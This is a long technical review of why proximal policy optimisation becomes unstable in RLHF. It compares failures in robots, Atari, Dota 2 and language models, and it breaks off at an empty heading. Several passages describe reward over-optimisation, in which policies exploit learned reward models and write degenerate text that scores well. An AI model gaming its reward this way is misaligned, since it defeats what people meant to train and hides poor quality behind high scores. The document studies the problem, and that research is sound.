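# Is the instability of PPO in training from human feedback specific to human feedback, or general to policy-gradient training at scale?

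## How PPO is used to train on human feedback, and what is meant by instability

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model so that people like its answers better. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to give answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for this last step, and many others followed. OpenAI had published PPO in 2017 and tried it out on simulated robots and video games.

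PPO soon gained a reputation for being unstable in RLHF. Runs failed, models drifted into producing odd text, and small changes in settings could ruin a run. The cause could be any of several changes that RLHF made at once: the reward became an estimate learned from human feedback, the actions became words, the networks grew from about ten thousand weights to billions, and the training was spread over several programs and many machines.

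### From the policy gradient to PPO

A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each possible next action. For a language model the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the state is the prompt plus everything written so far. Policy-gradient methods sample actions, see how they turned out, and shift the weights accordingly:

g = E[ A_t · ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) ]

Here ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) is the direction in weight space that makes the sampled action more likely, and A_t is a score for that action. The update makes the action more likely if A_t is positive and less likely if it is negative. The methods differ mainly in how they compute A_t and how far one batch of samples can move the policy.

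REINFORCE is the simplest of them. It samples a batch, sets A_t to the reward minus a baseline, makes one update and discards the batch. Suppose every answer scores between 7 and 9. With no baseline, REINFORCE raises the probability of every answer it samples, including the 7s, and favors the better answers only on average over a great many samples. With a baseline of 8, it immediately lowers the probability of sampled answers that score below 8. Subtracting the baseline reduces the noise in the gradient without changing its average, because the probabilities of all actions sum to one whatever the weights are, so a constant times ∇ log π averages out to zero.

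A single average for all answers is still crude, because some partly written answers are already likely to earn a low reward and others a high one. PPO therefore trains a critic, a second network V(s) that predicts the reward still to come from each point s in the answer. The advantage of an action a is Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q(s, a) is the expected reward after taking that action at s.

Nobody knows the true advantage, so PPO has to estimate it. The usual estimate is generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, worked out for simulated walking robots. It starts from the critic's prediction error at each step and adds up the later errors with fading weights:

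δ_t = r_t + γ V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

A_t = δ_t + (γλ) δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + …

The factor γ discounts later rewards. Lambert (2026) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that γ is normally 1 in language-model work because the aim is to improve the whole answer. The parameter λ sets how far the advantage estimate relies on the critic. At λ = 0, only the first error counts, so the estimate depends on the critic's very next prediction. At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the reward actually received minus V(s_t). This second estimate is right on average even when the critic is wrong, but it is noisier than the first, which is biased by the critic's mistakes.

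Schulman and colleagues thought bias was more harmful than variance, because more samples reduce noise, but a biased gradient can settle on a poor solution however much data it gets. A common value of λ for language models is 0.95, which makes the advantage estimates in a long answer depend heavily on the critic. If the reward arrives only at the end, a token 100 places earlier receives the final prediction error with a weight of 0.95^100, or about 0.006. Nearly all the rest of its advantage comes from changes in the critic's predictions along the way.

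REINFORCE is also wasteful, because it uses each sample once. PPO makes several updates on the same batch. After the first of them the samples come from a policy slightly different from the one in training, so PPO weights each action by the probability ratio:

ρ_t = π_new(a_t | s_t) / π_old(a_t | s_t)

Several updates on one batch with no restraint often lead to "destructively large policy updates", in the words of Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. Their remedy is to maximise a clipped objective:

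min( ρ_t A_t , clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t )

Suppose the old policy gave a sampled token a probability of 0.10, ε is 0.2, and the advantage is +2. At the first update, the ratio is 1 and the gradient pushes the token's probability up. Once the probability reaches 0.13, the ratio is 1.3, the plain term is 2.6, and the clipped term is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4. The minimum is 2.4 and stays there if the probability rises further, so the gradient is zero and this batch no longer pushes the probability up. If the advantage is instead −2 and the updates lower the probability to 0.07, the ratio is 0.7, the plain term is −1.4, and the clipped term is 0.8 × −2 = −1.6. The minimum is again the clipped term, so the batch no longer pushes the probability down.

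Taking the minimum matters when a token's probability has moved the wrong way. Suppose the advantage is −2, but the probability has risen from 0.10 to 0.13 because updates for other tokens changed weights that all tokens share. The unclipped term is −2.6 and the clipped term is −2.4. PPO uses −2.6, so the gradient still pushes the token's probability down.

So clipping only partly guards against large policy changes. It removes the incentive to push a token's ratio further past the clipping limit, but it does not pull back a ratio that has already overshot. If a token with a negative advantage has a ratio that has risen to 10, the unclipped term applies in full, so that one token can dominate an update. Clipping also does nothing at the first update on a batch, when every ratio is 1. Lambert, in *Lecture 4*, part of a course based on the textbook, points out that PPO with one pass over an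 undivided batch is simply a policy gradient with GAE. He gives two to six passes as typical. Two PPO runs may therefore differ a good deal in how much they rely on clipping.

GRPO, a PPO variant common in recent large runs, keeps the ratio and the clipping but drops the critic. Instead, it compares each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt.

### The RLHF pipeline

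The standard recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI turned the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. It begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate demonstrations that hired labelers wrote for about 13,000 prompts.

Next comes the reward model. Labelers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and each ranking yields a set of pairs with a winner y_w and a loser y_l. The reward model r gives every answer a score, and training minimises the pairwise logistic loss:

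−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A gap of 1 between two scores corresponds to a 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 3 to a 95% chance. The loss depends only on these gaps, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. For this reason, Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero. The loss also constrains the reward model only on the kind of answer that appears in the comparisons, and most of those answers came from models that had not yet been trained with PPO.

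In the last stage the policy writes an answer to a fresh prompt, the reward model scores it, and PPO updates the policy. No person is involved at this point. To keep the policy from exploiting the reward model, a KL penalty charges it for every token on which it departs from the reference model, a fixed copy from before reinforcement learning:

r_t = −β ( log π(a_t | s_t) − log π_ref(a_t | s_t) ), plus the reward model's score if t is the last token

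With β at 0.05, the penalty lowers the reward by about 0.035 for each token that the policy makes twice as likely as the reference model does. An answer of 300 such tokens would lose about ten points. Averaged over the policy's own samples, the sum of the differences in log probability is the KL divergence between the two models.

The original PPO paper also includes a KL penalty, which is easy to confuse with the one used in RLHF. The original version, proposed as an alternative to clipping, penalizes divergence from the policy one batch earlier. The RLHF version penalizes divergence from the fixed starting policy, which can become very large even if every update is small.

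This requires keeping four models in memory. The policy and the critic are trained, while the reward model and the reference model stay frozen. In his lecture, Lambert estimates that a model with seven billion weights takes about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so four take about 56, not counting gradients or optimiser state. Ouyang and colleagues started the critic from the reward model's weights, and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) does the same, so that the critic makes sensible predictions from the beginning. A critic that starts with a random output layer produces noisy advantages early in training, when good ones matter most for the policy.

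PPO applies the reward model's score only at the last token. The only reward at every other token is a small KL penalty. In a 500-token answer, the critic and λ therefore determine how much credit each token gets for that single score.

### What people call instability

Engineers and researchers use "instability" for at least four different problems, and a measure that detects one of them can miss another.

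**Over-optimisation** means that the reward model's score keeps rising while the real quality of the answers falls. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how quality usually improves with the score for a while, then starts to fall. The problem doesn't show in the reward curve, but it can show in the human win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which people prefer the trained model's answer to that of a fixed rival. Human judges are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a much larger "gold" reward model instead, both to label the training comparisons and to judge the result. Rising KL divergence also hints at over-optimisation, as does rising answer length where the reward model is biased towards long answers.

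**Training collapse** is a sudden or lasting fall in the very reward that training is maximising. Here the reward curve does show the problem, though rather late. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such runs, puts the first warnings 30 to 100 steps earlier, on other curves:

- Entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over next tokens, slides from about 0.4 per token towards 0.05 or less.
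- The spread of rewards within a batch shrinks towards zero.
- KL divergence jumps.
- The gradient norm, roughly the size of the change that a batch calls for, jumps as well.

The loss is a poor guide to whether training is stable. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) points out that in PPO the loss can fall while the gradient norm grows. A small gradient norm can also be a sign of trouble. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how GRPO can stall when all the sampled answers to a prompt are nearly identical. None is better than the others, so every advantage is zero and the gradient norm drops to almost nothing.

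There is no agreed threshold for a collapse. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) defines collapse in reasoning models as answers falling below a task-dependent length, such as 500 tokens on a set of mathematics problems, and accuracy staying at least 5% below its peak for 200 steps in a row. This definition excludes models that collapse into long, rambling answers.

**Policy drift** is growth in the KL divergence from the reference model, which the KL curve shows directly. Some drift is necessary, since a policy that never moves from the reference model has learned nothing. Lambert suggests that a slow rise to between 2 and 5 is healthy and that a value above 10 is a warning, though the ranges depend on the model and the task. The KL curve does not show whether the drift improved the policy, so the win rate is still needed.

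**Sensitivity to settings** can only be measured by repeating the training with different random seeds, learning rates or values of β and comparing the final rewards and win rates. Each run uses four large models, so repeats quickly add up to a lot of compute, and a claim that PPO is "sensitive" is weak if it rests on only a few of them.

Low entropy alone does not amount to training collapse, because a policy may become repetitive while its reward is still rising. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) uses the term "distribution collapse" for a loss of fluency and variety, and traces it to the objective itself. If the only aim is to maximize expected reward, the best policy puts all its probability on the single best answer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues that this is why the loss of variety persists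 despite careful tuning.

The phrase "reward collapse" adds to the confusion because papers use it for quite different things. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) uses it for a training collapse in which the reward drops abruptly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses it for a form of over-optimisation in which the reward implicit in DPO (a method that trains on comparisons directly, with no separate reward model) diverges from what people want. *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models* (2023) uses it for a failure of the reward model that occurs before PPO starts. Late in its training, the reward model produces the same distribution of scores for every prompt, however open or narrow the question.

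### Four explanations

**The learned reward is at fault.** On this view, PPO succeeds at maximising the reward, but the reward is flawed. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) argues that the policy maximises an estimate of what people want, that training keeps scoring new answers that may be unlike anything in the comparisons, and that the KL penalty alone does not prevent the policy from exploiting the estimate's errors. For over-optimisation this explanation is true almost by definition, since over-optimisation requires a gap between score and quality. An exact reward can leave such a gap too, if the rule checks only the final answer and people also care about the reasoning. Whether a bad reward model also makes the reward itself crash is a separate and much less obvious question.

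One view is that policy-gradient learning is unstable everywhere. Unlike a supervised model, which learns from fixed data, a policy produces its own data, so one bad update leads to bad samples that the next update has to learn from. The 2015 paper on generalized advantage estimation (GAE) named steady improvement on shifting data as one of the two main challenges for policy gradients, years before PPO was used to train chatbots. The other was the number of samples required, and the noise in the gradient grows with the length of the task. More recently, *Zero Collapse* (2026) attributes the instability to rewards that jump abruptly, and studies it in a simulated auction that involves no human judgement. If this view is right, the instability seen in training from human feedback is an existing problem of policy gradients.

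**One view is that PPO's components and settings were a poor fit for language models.** PPO was developed with small networks that learned from scratch and, in many tasks, received rewards along the way. A language model is already competent when PPO training begins, chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, and receives a single reward at the end of its response. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) attributes PPO's sensitivity to settings to sparse reward and inefficient exploration of the space of words, although it also warns that a poor reward model can mislead PPO. The critic may also contribute to the problem. Lambert notes that research has not established best practices for training a critic from a language model, and cites this as a reason GRPO does not use one. Some holders of this view want to fix these components and others want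 to remove them, but they agree that the problem comes from applying PPO to language models.

**The instability comes from the software and the scale of the runs.** Large runs usually sample answers with one program and train with another. The two can give the same token different probabilities even when their weights are identical, and the sampling program may also be using weights that are a few updates old. The mathematics then assumes one policy when there are really two. Lambert also warns that token-level ratios can behave erratically in long answers and in mixture-of-experts models, where a router sends each token through only a few of many sub-networks. Bugs, such as attaching the score to the wrong token, can also let a run continue while the model learns the wrong thing. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* gives a good reason to doubt that this is the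 whole explanation, observing that a mismatch between the programs does not explain why GRPO collapses in tasks where the similar PPO remains stable.

The explanations predict different things when one part of the set-up changes:

| Explanation | The reward becomes exact | PPO's special parts go | The task is not language | The run grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | The failures disappear | The failures remain | Stable with the true reward, unstable with a learned one | Longer training makes it worse; a larger reward model and more comparisons help |
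| Policy gradients in general | Collapse remains | Collapse remains, or worsens without clipping | The same failures appear | Longer tasks mean noisier gradients and more trouble |
| Poor fit to language | Collapse and sensitivity remain | Training becomes steadier | PPO works well with its usual settings | Longer answers hurt, through the critic and λ; model size matters less |
| Software and scale | Collapse remains | Collapse remains while the two programs disagree | Small runs in a single program are stable | Collapse becomes more common |

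Training with an exact reward is the best test of the first explanation, but it can't distinguish between the other three, because training should still collapse under all of them. Removing parts of PPO tests the second explanation against the third. The most direct test of the fourth is to make the sampling and training programs agree while changing nothing else.

Few real comparisons change only the reward. Many runs that use exact rewards also drop the critic by using GRPO instead of PPO, and Lambert reports that many turn off the KL penalty. When such a run behaves differently from an RLHF run, the reward may not be the cause. Different explanations can also be right for different failures in the same project. For example, a faulty reward model could account for over-optimisation, and mismatched software for a collapse.

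## PPO in video games and simulated robots

Before RLHF, researchers mostly used PPO to play video games and move simulated robots. In these tasks, a program computes the reward from, say, the points scored or the distance covered. These tasks have no reward model to exploit, so any failure must have another cause.

The robots are jointed bodies in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Hopper is a single leg, Walker2d is a pair of legs, HalfCheetah is a flat two-legged runner, and Humanoid is a whole body. The networks that control them are tiny, often two layers of 64 units, so researchers can repeat a run dozens of times, which almost nobody can afford to do with a language model.

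### Random seeds and network width

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) ran one algorithm ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and compared the average learning curves. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0016) and could have been mistaken for a difference between algorithms. Many papers at the time averaged fewer than five runs.

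The algorithm in that test was trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which PPO was meant to simplify. TRPO directly limits the KL divergence between the old and new policies at each update, which takes a lot of computation. PPO's worst result in the same study came from widening the policy network. When its two layers grew from 64 units each to 400 and 300, PPO's average score fell from 2790 to 61 on Hopper and from 2201 to −1180 on HalfCheetah. Widening the critic instead did far less harm.

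Henderson and colleagues give a likely reason in a footnote. Updates to the wide policy network moved the policy about 33 times as far, measured by KL divergence, as updates to the small one, and PPO's clipping did not prevent this. TRPO, which limits that divergence directly, scored about the same on Hopper with either network (2909 and 2828).

At its default settings, though, PPO was one of the steadier methods. The 95% interval for its mean score on Hopper was 2589 to 2847, compared with 607 to 2370 for DDPG, a popular off-policy method. So PPO was fairly reliable with settings someone had already tuned, but could fail badly after one reasonable-looking change.

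### How much of PPO's success came from clipping

Henderson and colleagues also found that public implementations of the same algorithm gave very different scores. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, looked at what OpenAI's standard PPO code did beyond the published algorithm. They list nine additions:

- For rewards, the code divides by a running standard deviation and clips the result to a fixed range.
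- For observations, it normalises to mean zero and variance one, then clips.
- The networks start from orthogonal weights scaled layer by layer, and use the tanh activation function.
- During training, the code sometimes lowers the learning rate over time, limits the size of the gradient, and clips how far the critic's predictions can move.

Engstrom and colleagues could afford a full test of only four: critic clipping, reward scaling, initial weights and the falling learning rate. They trained agents with all 16 combinations, searching for the best learning rate each time. All but critic clipping made a large difference. (Zheng and colleagues later tried reward scaling on a chat model.)

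They then gave PPO's additions to TRPO and took them away from PPO, training at least 80 agents for each score:

| Version | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the additions | 3292 | 2513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2735 | 2142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the additions | 3050 | 2466 | 1030 |
| TRPO without them | 2791 | 2043 | 586 |
| PPO without clipping, additions tuned | 2867 | 2371 | 831 |

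Most of PPO's apparent advantage over TRPO came from additions to the code around the algorithm. In their usual forms, PPO beats TRPO by 501 points on Walker2d, 470 on Hopper and 220 on Humanoid. Without the additions, PPO trails by 56 on Walker2d and leads by only 99 on Hopper and 88 on Humanoid. TRPO with the additions scores highest on Humanoid.

Clipping itself contributed little. The version without it beat stripped-down PPO on all three robots and roughly matched full PPO on Humanoid, though it scored 425 points lower than full PPO on Walker2d. The comparison somewhat favors the unclipped version, because Engstrom and colleagues searched for its best combination of additions but gave full PPO the standard set. The unclipped policy also used a learning rate five to seven and a half times lower, which took the place of clipping because smaller steps can also keep a policy from moving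 too far.

Measurements on Humanoid point the same way. The largest probability ratios consistently broke PPO's limit of 1.2, with or without the additions, yet the average KL divergence between successive policies stayed small. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that the optimiser's settings were doing much of the restraining, and that this is why PPO is so sensitive to the learning rate. (The AI company Cohere later found that clipping is rarely active in RLHF.)

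A much larger study found a greater benefit from PPO's objective. In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robots and varied over 50 design choices. Agents learned almost nothing when all the settings were chosen at random, so the team varied a few related choices at a time around a good configuration. For each option, they report the 95th percentile of the scores, which is roughly the best score an engineer would get in 20 tries.

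PPO's objective beat the plain policy gradient on all five robots. Andrychowicz and colleagues attribute this to data reuse, since the plain gradient doesn't correct for samples being out of date after several updates. This doesn't necessarily contradict Engstrom and colleagues, whose unclipped PPO still made that correction using the probability ratio. Something has to limit how far the policy moves on one batch, and clipping is a convenient way to do it, though there are others.

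The other choices that mattered most were these:

- **Starting policy.** Shrinking the initial weights of the last layer, so that the robot at first acts almost the same whatever it senses, raised the Humanoid score by 66%.
- **Normalised observations.** These were crucial on every robot except Hopper.
- **Learning rate and discount factor.** Both had strong effects, though a learning rate of 0.0003 worked well on all five robots.

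Clipping the critic's loss, a standard part of PPO code, lowered scores at every threshold tested. Normalising the critic's targets was crucial for two robots but hurt performance on Walker2d. KL-divergence penalties and entropy bonuses helped only on HalfCheetah.

These runs lasted one or two million time steps, and the score averaged performance over the whole run. The study therefore detects slow learning well but could easily miss a late collapse.

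### How a long run collapses

In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) trained PPO for longer, with 100 million frames on each of six Atari games and five million steps on four MuJoCo robots. They kept the usual networks and settings but never lowered the learning rate. PPO's performance collapsed in three of the games and on three of the robots, although the reward was exact.

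The explanation lies in the policy network's last hidden layer, whose outputs are called features. The final layer turns these features into action probabilities, so the policy can treat two states differently only if their features differ. Feature rank is the number of independent directions the features use. Moalla and colleagues count the directions needed to capture 99% of the variation across a batch.

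The collapse unfolds as follows:

1. The inputs to the feature layer's units (the pre-activations) grow steadily larger. This happened in every game and with every robot.
2. Many units die, meaning that they output zero for every state in the batch. Feature rank falls. It did so in five of the six games, and in seven of eight robot set-ups (four robots, each with two activation functions).
3. The features of different states begin to point along the same line. An update meant for one state now changes the policy in the others as well.
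4. Clipping stops limiting the change, and probability ratios move far outside the allowed range.
5. The policy ends up giving the same nearly uniform action probabilities in every state, and the score collapses.

Step 4 is easiest to see in a two-state example. Suppose only one feature is still alive, with a value of 1 in state x and 3 in state y. The policy chooses between two actions, each with probability 0.5 in both states, and the first action has a positive advantage in both. With ε at 0.1, clipping should stop the first action's probability at 0.55 in each state.

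The probability of the first action is σ(d) in state x and σ(3d) in state y, where d is the difference between the two output weights. As d grows, the probability in y reaches 0.55 first, at d = 0.067, and samples from y stop increasing d. The probability in x is then only 0.517, so samples from x keep increasing d until the probability in x reaches 0.55, at d = 0.2. By then the probability in y is 0.65, and its ratio is about 1.29 instead of 1.1.

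PPO clips each sample separately, which works only if updates for different states mostly don't interfere with each other. This is roughly true when the network has many active features. In Atari, Moalla and colleagues found extreme probability ratios mainly after the feature rank had fallen to single digits, and no clear link between rank and ratios while the rank was high. Their causal account therefore covers the last stage of the decline but does not explain why the pre-activations grow.

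The policy also does not recover. To test whether a network could still learn, the team took saved copies from different points in a run and trained each one to imitate a randomly initialised network. Later copies did worse at this, with a sharp drop around the collapse.

Monitoring for falling entropy, an early warning in many language-model runs, would not have detected this kind of collapse, because the collapsed policy has high entropy. The critic usually did not cause the collapse. In the game Phoenix, the critic's rank was still high after the policy's rank had collapsed. A bug is also an unlikely cause, since the collapse recurred when the team used CleanRL, a separate public code library.

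More passes over each batch made the collapse happen earlier, but it still occurred on Phoenix with the standard four passes when the run was extended to 200 million frames. Changing ε had no consistent effect.

Moalla and colleagues then tried to prevent the collapse. Their own remedy, proximal feature optimisation (PFO), adds a penalty for changing the pre-activations φ between the policy that collected the batch and the one in training:

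L = E[ Σ_t ‖ φ_new(s_t) − φ_old(s_t) ‖² ]

PFO kept the pre-activations smaller and the rank higher, and brought the ratios closer to their limits. No run with PFO collapsed in Phoenix or NameThisGame, the two Atari games where the team examined it most closely. These results are good evidence that the features matter, but they don't prove that rank is the cause of collapse. Limiting changes to the features also limits changes to the policy, so PFO may work partly by making updates smaller.

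Two changes to the Adam optimiser, which adjusts each weight using running averages of past gradients, helped less. Resetting those averages after every batch, or giving recent gradients more weight in one of them, raised the rank but did not reliably prevent collapse.

Sharing all but the last layers between the policy and the critic improved the worst runs in games with frequent rewards. It was harmful in Gravitar, where rewards are rare, because the critic's features collapsed first and made the policy collapse too. Sharing also became harmful in Phoenix when the team randomly hid 90% of the rewards.

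### Networks that stop learning

The test with saved copies measures what researchers call plasticity, a network's ability to learn something new. Juliani and Ash (2024) studied plasticity directly in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained PPO agents in rounds of 100 small mazes and changed the mazes between rounds by scrambling the pixels, swapping in new mazes, or adding new mazes to the old ones. They compared an agent that kept its weights with one that started each round from random weights.

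Under the first two changes, the agent that kept its weights did worse and worse. When mazes accumulated, it benefited somewhat from its earlier training but did worse than the fresh agent on mazes it had never seen. The new mazes came from the same generator as the old ones, so even training on nearly identical tasks left the network worse at learning than a randomly initialized one.

Larger weights and more dead units were both associated with poorer learning, which fits the pattern in Atari. Gradient size was not associated with poorer learning. The remedies that worked best keep the weights small or pull them back towards their starting values. Resetting only the final layer and plasticity injection, which adds a freshly initialised output layer, both failed. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network and is standard in language models, restored learning on the training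 mazes but not reliably on new ones.

The KL penalty in RLHF loosely resembles pulling weights back to their starting values, but it keeps the model's outputs close to the reference model's without directly constraining the weights. The network could therefore lose plasticity even while its outputs change little. The maze experiments do not test whether this happens.

### Ten months of Dota 2

PPO can succeed in long, large training runs. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI used PPO to train a network of 159 million weights to play the video game Dota 2. Training ran from June 2018 to April 2019, on batches of up to 2.9 million time steps. The system beat the world champions and then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public.

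The task resembles text generation in some ways. The network chose among 8,000 to 80,000 actions at each step, about the size of a language model's vocabulary, and a game took around 20,000 steps. GAE used the usual λ of 0.95. So neither a huge set of actions nor a long episode is enough to make PPO unstable.

The team did take care, however, to train on recent data and limit its reuse. Early on, they waited for whole games to finish before training on them, and the resulting gradients were thousands of updates out of date and "often useless or destructive". In smaller tests, using each sample two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and using it eight times could prevent the agent from becoming competent. The final system used each sample about once and updated the sampling policy roughly every minute. Andrychowicz and colleagues had found several passes over the data crucial,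 but in runs of about a million steps where samples were scarce, whereas OpenAI could generate more.

The run's 180 days of training took ten months because the team restarted training and returned to earlier versions. The team later trained a new agent from scratch on the final version of the game. After two months, with a fifth of the computation, it won over 98% of its games against the old agent, which had levelled off at a lower skill. This looks like the plasticity loss described by Juliani and Ash, but the old agent had also been through more than twenty changes to the game, the network or the training set-up, and Berner and colleagues did not establish the cause.

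*Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that bigger dense networks developed more inactive units in the critic and shrinking gradients late in training. Equally large networks with most of their connections removed largely avoided both problems.

### Does feature rank fall in language models?

The most direct test so far gives a mixed answer. Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO*, trained a model with four billion weights to click and type its way through simple web tasks. They used GRPO and an exact reward, given once at the end. The model succeeded 49% of the time before training, and the outcome depended on the learning rate:

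| Learning rate | Success after training | Rank in the late layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 53%, within the noise | No damage reported |
| 0.00001 | 33% | Destroyed |
| 0.00002 | 0% | As high as before training, or higher |

Only the middle row fits the pattern seen in Atari. In the agents in the bottom row, which collapsed completely, the features still used many directions, and the damage was in how the model turned those features into tokens. In a model twice the size, rank and ability were no longer correlated. Each damaging learning rate was tested in only two or three runs, so the pattern needs to be replicated. Raising the learning rate and then lowering it prevented the collapse, much as a falling rate had helped PPO on the robots.

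Rank can even rise as a model gets worse. Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, trained a model with 0.6 billion weights using ordinary supervised training, with no reinforcement learning. Training repeatedly on the same eight examples made its loss on unseen text 75% higher than a healthy model's, while one measure of rank nearly doubled. A learning rate that was too high also damaged the model but lowered some rank measures. Checking only for falling rank would therefore have identified the worst model as the healthiest.

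Other work on language models explores parts of the same idea. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models*, hypothesise that successive rounds of fine-tuning confine features to fewer directions and make later learning harder. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) describes interference in models trained on checked answers, where learning to solve some problems makes the model worse at others. This resembles the two-state example, where an update for x changed the policy in y, though interference can occur without a loss of rank.

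### What carries over to RLHF

In video games and simulated robots, PPO can collapse, and can be very sensitive to its settings, even when the reward is exact, so a learned reward cannot be the only cause of its instability. The results also count against software and scale as the only causes, because small networks collapsed in ordinary runs while the far larger Dota 2 system kept improving for months. These experiments had no reward model, so they provide no evidence about over-optimisation of one.

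It is less clear how much of the detail applies to language models. The robot policies started from random weights and worked best when they nearly ignored their input at first. A language model's answer depends on the prompt from the first update, and its features already distinguish a wide range of texts. Moalla and colleagues also used networks without normalisation layers and didn't test Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models. Pretraining may make features slower to collapse, but it also gives the model more learned abilities that a bad update could destroy.

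The number of updates differs just as much. The published Atari settings, with four passes per batch, give about half a million gradient updates, whereas an RLHF run usually makes thousands. An RLHF run may therefore be too short for a slow loss of rank to matter. But a short run doesn't protect against faster failures, since the web agents show that a language model can collapse quickly if the learning rate is too high.

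The difference in rewards is the one most likely to make PPO less stable in RLHF. The simulated robots receive a reward at every step, and Berner and colleagues found that extra rewards for events such as collecting resources were important to training in Dota 2. A chat model receives only one score per answer. In the Atari games, rare rewards damaged the critic first, and the damage spread to the policy through the layers they shared. Ouyang and colleagues used a separate network for the critic, which prevents damage from spreading through shared layers, but a damaged critic can still harm the policy by producing inaccurate advantage estimates.

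## The first models trained on human preferences, and attempts to reproduce them

In most of the failures that the first RLHF teams described, training did not collapse and PPO raised the reward as intended, but the text got worse or improved in ways the researchers hadn't wanted. The clearest account of a collapse comes from a later group that reused the method.

OpenAI did the earliest work. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a happy or a descriptive style, and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) again used Reddit posts, with models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. InstructGPT followed in 2022. Soon afterwards, Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant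 with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) trained chat assistants in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

### Higher scores, worse text

In a simple test by Ziegler and colleagues, the reward came from a classifier that scored text on whether it sounded like a positive product review. Without a KL penalty, the policy wrote strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" An entropy bonus, which game-playing agents often use to keep their actions varied, led to similar gibberish. In both cases the policy over-optimised the reward, producing text that the classifier scored highly but no reader would want.

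The same test gave an early comparison of a known reward with a learned one. Using a smaller model, the team trained some policies directly on the classifier's score and others on reward models fitted only to simulated comparisons, in which the text with the higher classifier score always won. With 20,000 to 60,000 comparisons, the learned reward worked nearly as well as the classifier's score, and sometimes worked faster early in training. So a learned reward did not by itself destabilise PPO, although the team held the KL divergence near 8 in these runs, which left little room for over-optimisation.

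To measure the decline in quality, Stiennon and colleagues trained policies with different values of the penalty coefficient β against one reward model, then asked labelers to compare the policies' summaries with those written by the original Reddit posters. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With a weaker penalty and more optimisation, people liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted. Eventually, the summaries it scored higher tended to be the ones people liked less.

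Over-optimisation can occur without PPO or a learned reward. Stiennon and colleagues also optimised ROUGE, a formula that counts how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. They used best-of-N sampling, which draws N summaries from a model and keeps the one with the highest score, without further training. Quality still peaked and then fell, sooner than it did with the reward models. When best-of-N and PPO reached the same average reward, labelers rated their summaries about equally good, although PPO had moved further from the starting model. This is strong evidence that over-optimisation comes from an imperfect score, whatever method maximises it.

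Bai and colleagues found a way to detect the problem that takes fewer resources. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained the policy against only one of them. The two reward models gave similar scores early in training, but later the unused one gave lower scores. Larger reward models were more robust. The check can miss problems, since two reward models trained on the same kind of data can make the same mistakes.

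They also noticed a pattern in how the reward grew. Over much of training, the reward model's score rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. They explain this by supposing that the policy has moved only a small distance d:

KL ≈ a·d² and reward gain ≈ b·d, so reward gain ≈ (b / √a) · √KL

KL divergence is never negative and is zero when the two policies are identical. Its slope is therefore zero at the starting policy, and for small changes it grows with the square of d. The reward's slope is not zero there, because the policy had not yet been trained on it, so the reward changes in proportion to d. If the reward rises by one point at a KL divergence of 4, it rises by two points at 16 and four points at 64.

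The lines for different model sizes were roughly parallel when the team used the same reward model for all of them. PPO was therefore behaving quite predictably for most of these runs. The pattern concerns the reward model's score, however, and cannot reveal when people would start to dislike the answers. (A later study fitted a formula for that.)

### Two bad seeds out of four

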